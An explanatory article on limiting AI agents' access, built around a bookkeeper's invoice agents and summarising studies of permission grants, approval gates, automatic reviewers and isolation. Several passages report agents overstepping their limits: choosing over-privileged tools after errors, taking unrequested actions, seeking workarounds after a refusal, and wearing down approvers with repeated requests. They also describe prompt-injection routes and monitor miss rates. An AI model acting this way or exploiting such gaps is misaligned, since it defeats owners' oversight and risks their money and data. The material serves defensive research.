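A loose grant matters more when an agent doesn't reliably choose the plan that needs the least access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, including databases, business and healthcare. Six of the models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Each scenario had one task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were ordinary tools, and the other three had more power than necessary, such as administrator rights or a way around an approval step. Calls to the ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary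 error, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, and its choice counted as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made over-privileged choices most often, in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Over-privileged choices became more common after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

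General safety training didn't reliably help. After two small models were trained to refuse harmful requests, the rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training Qwen3-8B specifically on choosing tools lowered its rate to 27.0%.

The researchers deliberately built errors and unnecessary power into the scenarios, so these rates don't describe everyday work. Newer models may also choose better. A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models with the same scenarios, adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. The rate for Qwen3.5-397B fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, and to 2.9% when the agent was also instructed to use the least powerful tool. Labels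 giving each tool's response time, which was irrelevant, did not lower the rate for any model.

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Many agents tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but can't replace it. For the bookkeeper, this means removing tools that the grant doesn't need, so that the agent can't turn to them after an error.

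### Ways to produce a grant

A person or a program has to write these limits, and a busy bookkeeper won't fill in eight fields for every request. The main options are fixed roles, rules written by hand, and rules that software derives from the task.

**Fixed roles** take the least work. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow role-based controls can read or change more sensitive data than anyone intended. A role still makes a good outer limit. Noyan proposes using it that way, then narrowing access for each task and forbidding certain combinations. How well this works depends on whether the administrator foresaw the task.

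**Rules written by hand** can be much more precise. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed a rule language in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation, rules for the invoices might be:

```
allow search_mail   when mailbox == "invoices" and since == "2026-12-01"
allow pay           when amount <= 500 and account in supplier_accounts
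allow send_message  when to == "accountant@firm.example"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule applies to a single call, so a separate check has to track the $2,000 total. In one benchmark, hand-written rules stopped every attack. But Progent's guarantees depend on those rules being correct and complete, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write rules.

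**Progent can also generate the rules.** A language model writes the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For each change, a logic solver determines whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. Changes that allow no new calls take effect automatically, and any others need approval.

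Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, they automatically approved every wider set of rules to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules, which was based on the user's request, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% on its own, so it provided most of the protection. A rival defence that removed whole tools without considering their arguments stopped fewer attacks and also prevented more useful work.

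**MiniScope** (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the scopes that services already offer, using each service's documentation to determine which calls each scope permits. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers them all while minimising the sum of the number of calls each scope permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a larger total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. The user then approves the scopes once, for the session or permanently.

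The experiment covered ten real applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set in only 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by at most 7%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user.

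MiniScope can't grant permissions narrower than the service's own scopes. It doesn't protect against a call to the same tool with different arguments, so an agent that is allowed to write to the accountant can also write to Bob. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie, the task alone doesn't determine which one the agent gets.

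**Conseca**, from *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a language model to write a complete policy before the agent starts. The model receives the request and only context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It never sees the contents of messages, so a malicious email can't influence the policy. When the request was to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It didn't allow deletion. Each rule comes with a plain-language reason that a person can check, and ordinary software enforces the rules.

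In a test with 20 office and file tasks, a Gemini 1.5 Pro agent completed an average of 14.0 without any policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under one that banned all changes. When an email told the agent to forward messages about security problems, the agent without a policy did so even when its task was only to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test is small, and the policies depend on how well the model interprets what the user wants. The model also can't predict what a request like "do what my manager's email asks" will require.

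For the accountant's summary, the methods would give quite different protection:

| Method | Likely rule | Could the agent send the summary to Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | Bookkeeping assistants may send mail | Yes |
| MiniScope | This agent may send mail during this session | Yes |
| Progent | This agent may send mail to the accountant | Only if someone approves a wider rule |
| Conseca | The same, with a reason attached | Only if the model wrote the rule too loosely |

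A small firm with a monthly routine could have software draft the rules once, correct them by hand, and reuse them with new dates.

### Access that is safe alone and dangerous together

A grant can allow a theft even when each permission in it is narrow, because some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that reads private mail can't leak it without a way to send something out. Even if it can send, it may still be safe as long as nobody else can influence it. The danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and an outward channel, known as the "lethal trifecta". The attack through a broad GitHub token, in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish data from private ones, needed all three.

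A guideline called the Agents Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the system checks this limit before it grants any further access. They count any ability to send or change things as an outward channel.

The mail agent breaks the rule because anyone can email the firm, the mailbox is private, and the summary goes out by mail. Withdrawing its access to the mailbox before it sends the summary wouldn't help, because the model still has the messages in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep the properties attached to the session until the system discards that context. In their simulated example, an agent reads private code on an attacker's instructions and tries to publish it. The ceiling blocks this attempt and another about 15 minutes after the agent's access to the code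 has ended.

Sub-agents inherit the properties too, so splitting the mail agent in two isn't enough. A trusted step between them has to clean the data, or the owner has to approve an exception. For the invoices, ordinary software could accept only a supplier from the list, a short invoice number, an amount and a payment status. A second agent in a new session would write the summary from these fields. It would hold private data and be able to send mail, but it would never receive text written by a stranger.

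### Follow each piece of data

Wei and Xiong label each value with where it came from and who may receive it. This is more precise than treating a whole session as tainted, which lets one suspicious email restrict everything the agent does afterwards. A value derived from several others inherits all their restrictions, so a summary of the invoices is as confidential as the invoices, and the mail gateway releases it only to someone the grant names.

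CaMeL is a system that does this for agents. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it as an isolated planner that writes its plan in a limited form of Python, plus a special interpreter that tracks untrusted inputs. With the invoices, it could work like this:

1. The planning model sees the bookkeeper's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the details, pays the suppliers and sends the summary.
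2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs the amount on an invoice, it passes the invoice to a second model that can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter labels the answer as coming from that email, and keeps the label on every value it computes from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The account number has to come from the supplier list, and the recipient of the summary has to come from the bookkeeper.

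If an invoice contains the words "also copy finance-bob", those words may end up in a field of the summary, but they can't add a recipient, because the program was finished before any model read the invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with systems that simply permit outgoing mail, where an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible-looking message.

The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL affects how many tasks an agent completes, and that developers have to rebuild the agent's internals to use it. Like Conseca, a planner that can't read the mail has difficulty with a request to do whatever an email asks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. CaMeL suits the invoices well, since the bookkeeper can describe every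 step without having seen any of the invoices.

### Blocked work and wrong descriptions

The main objection to tight grants is that they stop agents from doing useful work. Conseca's agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20 on average, partly because its policies refused steps that weren't strictly necessary. For example, the agent tried to create an empty file before writing a summary to it, and couldn't find another way when the policy blocked that step. Parkinson and colleagues concede that the Rule of Two also blocks legitimate work, such as a developer moving private code to a public repository.

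Progent's results suggest that this drawback can be small when the rules fit the task. But benchmark tasks are usually clearer than office requests, and a user who meets too many refusals will probably go back to a broad role. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore argues that a test of such a system should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

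A wrong description of a tool is harder to notice. Suppose the text-recognition program in plan A secretly sends its maker a copy of each invoice. If the program's contract doesn't mention this, plan A passes the authority test and the guarantee fails without warning. The same happens under the Rule of Two if someone labels the program as having no outward channel. MiniScope likewise assumes that tools do what their documentation says. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

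Wei and Xiong want the service's operator, or an auditor it has authorised, to sign each contract for a specific version of the service. After an update, the enforcement point refuses calls until there is a new contract. The signature shows who made the description, but even an honest operator can get it wrong. Few services publish contracts like these today, so the bookkeeper should keep the number of tools small. The text-recognition program doesn't need the internet, so a firewall rule could block its connections, which would protect the invoices even if the program's description were false.

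## Decide when the agent may get more access, and who approves

The bookkeeper's grant will eventually be too narrow. For example, a supplier may send an invoice for $640, which the payment agent can't pay under its $500 limit. A $5,000 limit would have avoided the interruption, but a single bad payment could then cost ten times as much. A broad grant includes access the agent doesn't normally use, which it could misuse by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Under a narrow grant, the agent has to ask the user for more access often, and if the user stops reading the requests, the grant protects less than it seems to.

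### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 Anthropic engineering post by John Hughes. Writers on this problem often cite the figure, but Hughes doesn't say how many users or prompts it covers, or how many of the approved actions were harmful. The rate could be high because users are careless, or because careful users mostly see reasonable requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

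*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than usual about the damage.

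Frequent approval also doesn't show that a user trusts the agent more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that widens a grant because the user keeps clicking "approve" could be giving the agent more access just because the user is tired.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without review. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about anything the first flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person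 takes over.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true value of that last rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

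Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Sort actions before the agent asks

The number of requests depends on which actions need one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends whatever remains to a person. It classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For office work, the amount and the recipient are good measures of damage:

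1. Forbid actions that the task never needs and that could do serious harm, such as paying an unknown account.
2. Allow actions that someone can easily undo, and others if the amount is small and the recipient is known.
3. Ask about the rest.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Amount | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the summary | Yes | None | Nobody yet | Allow |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | Up to $500 | Listed supplier | Allow, up to $2,000 in total |
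| Pay an invoice | Rarely | $500.01 to $1,000 | Listed supplier | Ask |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | Over $1,000 | Listed supplier | Forbid; the bookkeeper pays it |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | Any | Anyone else | Forbid |
| Send the summary | No | None | The named accountant | Allow |
| Send the summary | No | None | A colleague of the accountant | Ask |
| Change the supplier list or a limit | Perhaps too late | Any | Any | Forbid |

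The agent has no way to request a forbidden action, so the bookkeeper can't approve one with a hurried click. The bookkeeper has to perform the action personally or change the rules outside the task.

The "ask" group should stay small, though people tend to put most kinds of action in it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in a group that reviewed every action individually. People in the rule-setting group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

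Nothing real was at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment ended. Still, a rule that requires the agent to ask only postpones the decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends adjusting the boundary when too many mundane actions need review, preferably with narrow rules, because allowing every command that begins with "python" would remove most of the boundary.

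### What a request should show

An approval prompt that describes only the next step can hide that the step breaks the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the reviewer has to know what went into the file to see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

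Their interface quotes the original instruction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient from a record the agent can't change. It states the combined consequence in one place and links it to the recorded steps behind it. They compared it with three simpler displays in a study of 80 volunteers:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
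| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Reviewers with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and took twice as long as with a short description. The extra time is practical for a few requests a week but hardly for a hundred a day.

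Commands are harder to judge, because the same command can have different effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file in the project. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container, reports the observed effects to a reviewing model, and then keeps or reverses the result. In tests where a harmless-looking tool did hidden damage, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. This approach works for files, which software can restore, but not for payments, which nobody can try out and then take back.

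### Tie the approval to one operation

An informed approval is of little use if the agent can apply it to a different action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) that a compromised agent must be unable to create its own approval, and that the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into a chat doesn't meet the first requirement if the agent can write to that chat, and approval for a whole session doesn't meet the second. European payment rules already tie a payer's approval code to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code.

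The signed mandate for a single payment described earlier meets both tests if the agent can't access the signing key. If the payment service doesn't accept mandates, a gateway that the agent can't control can serve the same purpose. The gateway stores the proposed payment, has the bookkeeper sign it on a phone, checks that it is still permitted, and makes the payment only once.

The gateway should also write the request from its own record, and show any explanation from the agent separately, marked as untrusted. This keeps the agent from misrepresenting its own request. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers, but no humans. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 98% when trusted software wrote it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

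The gateway should also hold the login. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) assigns this job to a "custodian", which uses a password or token only for the approved operation. A misled agent can then propose a payment but has no login to reuse afterwards.

The gateway has to check the payment again just before making it because, as Zhou and Zhang note, an approval may no longer be valid by the time a delayed action runs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. The system rejects the order because its approval refers to an earlier version of the agent's authority. The bookkeeper's gateway should likewise refuse a payment if the supplier has been removed from the list since the approval.

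Under the rule that Kodathala and colleagues propose, one approval can cover several calls if it sets a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. Each call must match every approved detail, except those the approval expressly leaves open within a stated bound. For example, a person could approve "up to three payments to this supplier, at most $700 each, by Friday." Approving "payments over $500" would not be enough, because it leaves the recipient open.

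An agent can also wear the approver down with repeated requests. In tests with a simulated approver, this flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against the design by Kodathala and colleagues. The gateway should therefore merge duplicate requests and lock the agent out after several refusals.

### The $640 invoice

Suppose the agents have paid $900 so far and then find an invoice for $640 from the firm's stationer, who is on the supplier list. The amount is above the limit for automatic payment but within the range where the agent may ask. The bookkeeper receives this request:

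| Part of the request | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Up to $500 per invoice and $2,000 in total | The grant |
| Exact payment | $640 to the stationer's account, for invoice 2093 | Account from the supplier list; amount and number from the invoice |
| Consequence | $140 above the invoice limit; total spending rises to $1,540 | The gateway's running total |
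| Evidence | The invoice, the purchase order and recent payments to the stationer | The firm's records |
| What approval covers | This payment, once, before 6 p.m. today | The gateway |

The bookkeeper should find out why the bill is so high. If there's no purchase order, the bookkeeper can call the stationer, using a number from the firm's own records, to check whether the invoice is genuine. Approving this invoice leaves the limit for the next one at $500. If the stationer charges this much every month, it's better to raise the limit for that supplier than to approve the same exception every time.

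If the bookkeeper refuses, the agent should list the invoice as unpaid and move on. Agents often look for a workaround after a refusal, so OpenAI instructs its coding agent not to pursue the same outcome another way. A user can override a refusal by OpenAI's automatic reviewer, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

### Elastic least privilege

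Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more general way to handle extra access in October 2026. Under elastic least privilege, an agent can borrow access for a short time and pays for it from a budget. The scheme has five parts:

- The baseline is the small amount of access the agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most its owner will let it borrow.
- The ceiling forbids dangerous combinations, such as those that break the Rule of Two, whatever the agent can afford.
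- A lease sets how long the agent may keep borrowed access. The suggested maximum is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The budget pays for borrowed access by the minute and refills over time. When it runs out, the agent falls back to the baseline.

The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

where the sum covers each piece of borrowed access. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's rights. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of the three dangerous properties (untrusted content, private data and an outward channel) the session has accumulated. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the ceiling forbids the third. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests.

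For example, a coding assistant's baseline lets it read public issues, which count as untrusted content. It has to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access to the public repository adds an outward channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute.

Suppose the assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault and then asks to write. Because this is its second request, *h* for writing is about 1.22, and the charge rises to 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units per minute. If it finishes in another six minutes and gives up both permissions, it has used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. The agent can see these charges before it chooses a plan.

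A request that the budget can't cover goes to the owner. In the simulated attack mentioned earlier, an agent that is supposed to be summarising issues asks for one private repository after another. The budget covers only the first eight. The owner then sees a single request for 22 more, which is easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal without experimental results. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation to make the behaviour visible, and they leave open whether agents will respond to prices. The earlier experiment with labelled tools suggests some would. The limits also hold only if the agent has no access outside the system that issues the leases. Even then, the budget limits how long an agent has access, but the agent can copy a repository in seconds. For the bookkeeper's payments, a fixed limit and approval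 of each payment would give more protection than a price.

### Budgets for people came first

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on risky access. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average employee with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. Later schemes let employees buy tokens in a market, punished those who overspent, or flagged them for an audit.

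Parkinson and colleagues explain why such schemes were hard to run. Someone had to set a price for every task, and employees had to weigh that price each time they needed something. If unused budget expired at the end of a period, employees had a reason to spend it all. The schemes also relied on employees wanting to avoid an audit.

Software can compare prices at every step without tiring, and a budget that refills continuously gives less reason for a burst of spending at the last minute. But someone still has to set the prices, and the system has to enforce the budget because the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent.

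### A model or a person as approver

The main argument for letting a model approve commands is that people's attention lapses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Anthropic, which sells the product, made both comparisons.

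Independent results are less favourable. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic approvers of three coding agents on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. For example, an agent might be told to delete old files, but not that it may delete only the user's own. Claude Code's approver let through 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. Stronger models didn't reliably do better.

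Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that were not written anywhere the approver could see. The user would often know such a rule, which is the main advantage of asking a person. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the approvers let through only 8% to 26% of these actions, and the agents proposed none in 384 new runs. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's would be. For the bookkeeper, a precise grant would probably help more than a better reviewing model.

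A model can also be misled, which is the usual objection to automatic approval. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where OpenAI's reviewer approved commands it should have stopped, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool results from its classifier so that neither can mislead it. But when a command identifies a job only by number, the classifier may then have no way to determine whose job it is.

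In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate without auto mode was 0.09%, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

A reviewing model may also rate an action as unauthorised and still approve it. In one run by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. No model should therefore be able to waive a fixed limit, such as the bookkeeper's $500 limit.

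A reviewing model makes sense for frequent, reversible actions, such as edits to a draft, because a person would soon stop reading the prompts. Payments above the limit are rare and hard to recover, so the bookkeeper should decide those. A model could still check each request first and point out anything odd, as long as it can only refuse the payment or pass it to the bookkeeper.

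## Separate agents and people that share a machine

The bookkeeper's approval of large payments protects the firm only if no other program on the machine can pay without it. The bookkeeper is still signed in to the payment account in a browser profile on the cloud computer that the three agents share, so any agent that can open that profile can make large payments without approval.

A trust boundary surrounds the people and things that a designer assumes may affect one another. A shared machine usually sits inside a single trust boundary until someone divides the machine, because an operating system gives all the programs in one user account much the same rights over that account's files.

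### What an agent leaves behind

Between sessions, most of what an agent needs to resume its work stays on the machine, where other agents may be able to use it.

| What stays | What another agent gains by reading it | What another agent gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser profile | Every open session | A new sign-in or extension that is there for the next task |
| Saved tokens and settings | Every service the tokens open | A tool connection that leads to a different server |
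| Conversation transcripts | Private messages and pasted passwords | A false history for an agent that resumes the conversation |
| Memory notes and instruction files | What the first agent knows about its user | Instructions that the first agent follows with its own access |
| Scheduled jobs | A list of what runs, and when | Commands that run later under someone else's account |
| Running programs | Sometimes the credentials they started with | Actions through a program that is still signed in |

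OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, keeps logins for messaging services, tokens for MCP servers, and transcripts in one folder, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*. Any program with access to the files can read the transcripts. Claude Code has a similar folder and doesn't encrypt its transcripts. Anthropic lists login credentials, sub-agents' memory, and the state of background jobs among the files that stay in the folder until the user deletes them.

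Moving passwords into a secret store helps only once someone deletes the old copies. OpenClaw lets owners replace a password in the settings with a reference to such a store, but warns that an agent with file or command-line tools can still read a plaintext copy left in an old file.

Changing a file can do more harm than reading one, because another agent or person may act on the change later, using their own access. Suppose a forged invoice leads the mail agent to add a line to a shared memory file, giving a new bank account for the stationer. The next morning the payment agent loads the file as part of its own notes and pays the new account. The mail agent has then caused a payment, though nobody gave it payment rights. The bookkeeper's rule that account numbers must come from the supplier list would stop this payment, but only if the mail agent can't edit that list.

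### Seven ways to keep agents apart

The table lists the weakest separation first. A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network, but they still run on the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

| Separation | What it stops | What still gets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Some accidents | Mistakes and successful injections | Almost nothing |
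| Session labels | Mixed-up conversations | Tools that ignore the label, and direct access to the files | Settings to maintain |
| Separate folders | Accidental overwriting | Any command that names another folder | Very little |
| Operating-system users | Access to another account's private files | Administrators, shared folders, services running on the same machine | A permission for every shared file |
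| Containers | Also access to other agents' processes and internal networks | Flaws in the shared kernel, the host's administrator | More memory, and more software to update |
| Virtual machines | Also most attacks through a shared kernel | The host's administrator | Start-up time and usually an hourly price |
| Separate hosts | Also damage from a takeover of one host | Accounts and messages that the agents still share | Another machine to run, perhaps with another administrator |

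### OpenClaw's single boundary

In OpenClaw, a gateway is the program that connects a group of agents to their chat channels, tools and logins. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats each gateway as one trust boundary, suitable for one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent on the gateway can use whatever tools that agent has. A session key is a label that only routes messages to the right conversation and doesn't establish who may read them.

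The defaults for which other conversations an agent can read have changed more than once. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026), a February entry in a public database of software flaws, reported that agents on shared gateways could reach more conversations than some owners had intended. The fix added a visibility setting that by default limited an agent to its current conversation and any it had started from there. In April, GitLab's *GHSA-fwjq-xwfj-gv75* (2026) reported that one tool still ignored the setting.

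In September the maintainers widened agents' default access. Unless the owner has chosen otherwise, an agent with session tools can now list, read and search the conversations of every agent on the gateway, including conversations with other users, and can message those agents. For owners who had never changed the settings, upgrading turned on this wider access, although the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), carried a warning near the top. OpenClaw's *Configuration* listed the same defaults in late October. Agents with the message tool can also send messages across conversations and chat services by default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

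Owners can narrow this. The value "self" limits an agent to its current conversation, and "agent" limits it to its own conversations, which may include those with other people. Owners can also list which agents may contact each other, or turn ordinary contact off. Sandboxing an agent restricts what it can read of other conversations, but doesn't hide its own from agents outside the sandbox.

The maintainers reject reports that the open defaults are a vulnerability. Their position is consistent, because a setting inside one program can't protect users from each other when their agents can run commands on the same machine. The defaults are also convenient for one person with a few agents. They are more dangerous for an owner who later adds a colleague or customer to the gateway and assumes that separate chats are private. Users who distrust each other need separate gateways, preferably under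 separate operating-system accounts or on separate hosts.

Claude Code sessions can also message each other, but they share less. According to Anthropic, a message contains only text written by the sending session's model, never that session's history or files.

### Files outside the folder

An OpenClaw agent starts in its own workspace folder, but OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* describes the workspace as "not a hard sandbox". Unless the owner turns on sandboxing, the agent can open a file anywhere else by giving its full path.

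An agent's tools may have even broader access. An MCP server on the user's machine runs as a separate program, typically with all of the user's file permissions. The user may approve a call to a narrowly described tool, but the approval doesn't restrict which files the server can open.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for servers where this exposes files. They catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified the 4,806 that they could start and examine. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although their category suggested another purpose. This is only a first screening, since some of them may have good reason to do so, as a memory tool does when it saves files.

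They then chose suspicious tools for closer testing. For each one, they estimated which folders it needed and planted fake credentials outside them. A case counted only if all three of these results held:

1. Without a sandbox, a manipulated request made the tool go beyond those folders, in most cases by disclosing the fake credentials.
2. In a sandbox that allowed only the necessary folders, an ordinary request still worked.
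3. In the same sandbox, the manipulated request failed.

They confirmed 150 cases. They also reported 13 findings to developers, including two flaws in Anthropic's Git server, a tool for working with code repositories. Anthropic has fixed both.

The 150 cases don't give a rate for MCP servers in general, because the researchers tested only suspicious-looking tools that they could run. The sandbox contained every case, but the third condition guaranteed that. The folder limits were partly a language model's guesses, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how accurate those guesses were. The individual cases are still convincing evidence that approving a tool call didn't confine these tools, and that a sandbox did without breaking the ordinary request.

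An MCP server should run inside the same isolation boundary as the agent that uses it. If a mail agent has its own account but its tools run under a bookkeeper's account, the tools can still open the bookkeeper's files.

### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues that an agent should have its own account on the machine, like another human user. It points out that people rarely give even someone they trust full rights to their account. The agent would have its own home folder and would need the owner's explicit permission to access anything else. Its internet traffic would go through a proxy (a program that passes on requests) with a list of allowed destinations. The owner would also cap the agent's use of memory and processor time.

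The proposal includes no experiment, but it relies on file permissions that operating systems have enforced for decades. For example, Anthropic says these permissions prevent other standard accounts on a machine from reading the Claude desktop app's files, though administrators can still read them. On Windows and Linux, the app doesn't encrypt the user's sign-ins to plugin servers, so an agent with administrator rights could read them. An agent also shouldn't be able to start containers, because on many systems a user who can do that can access the whole disk.

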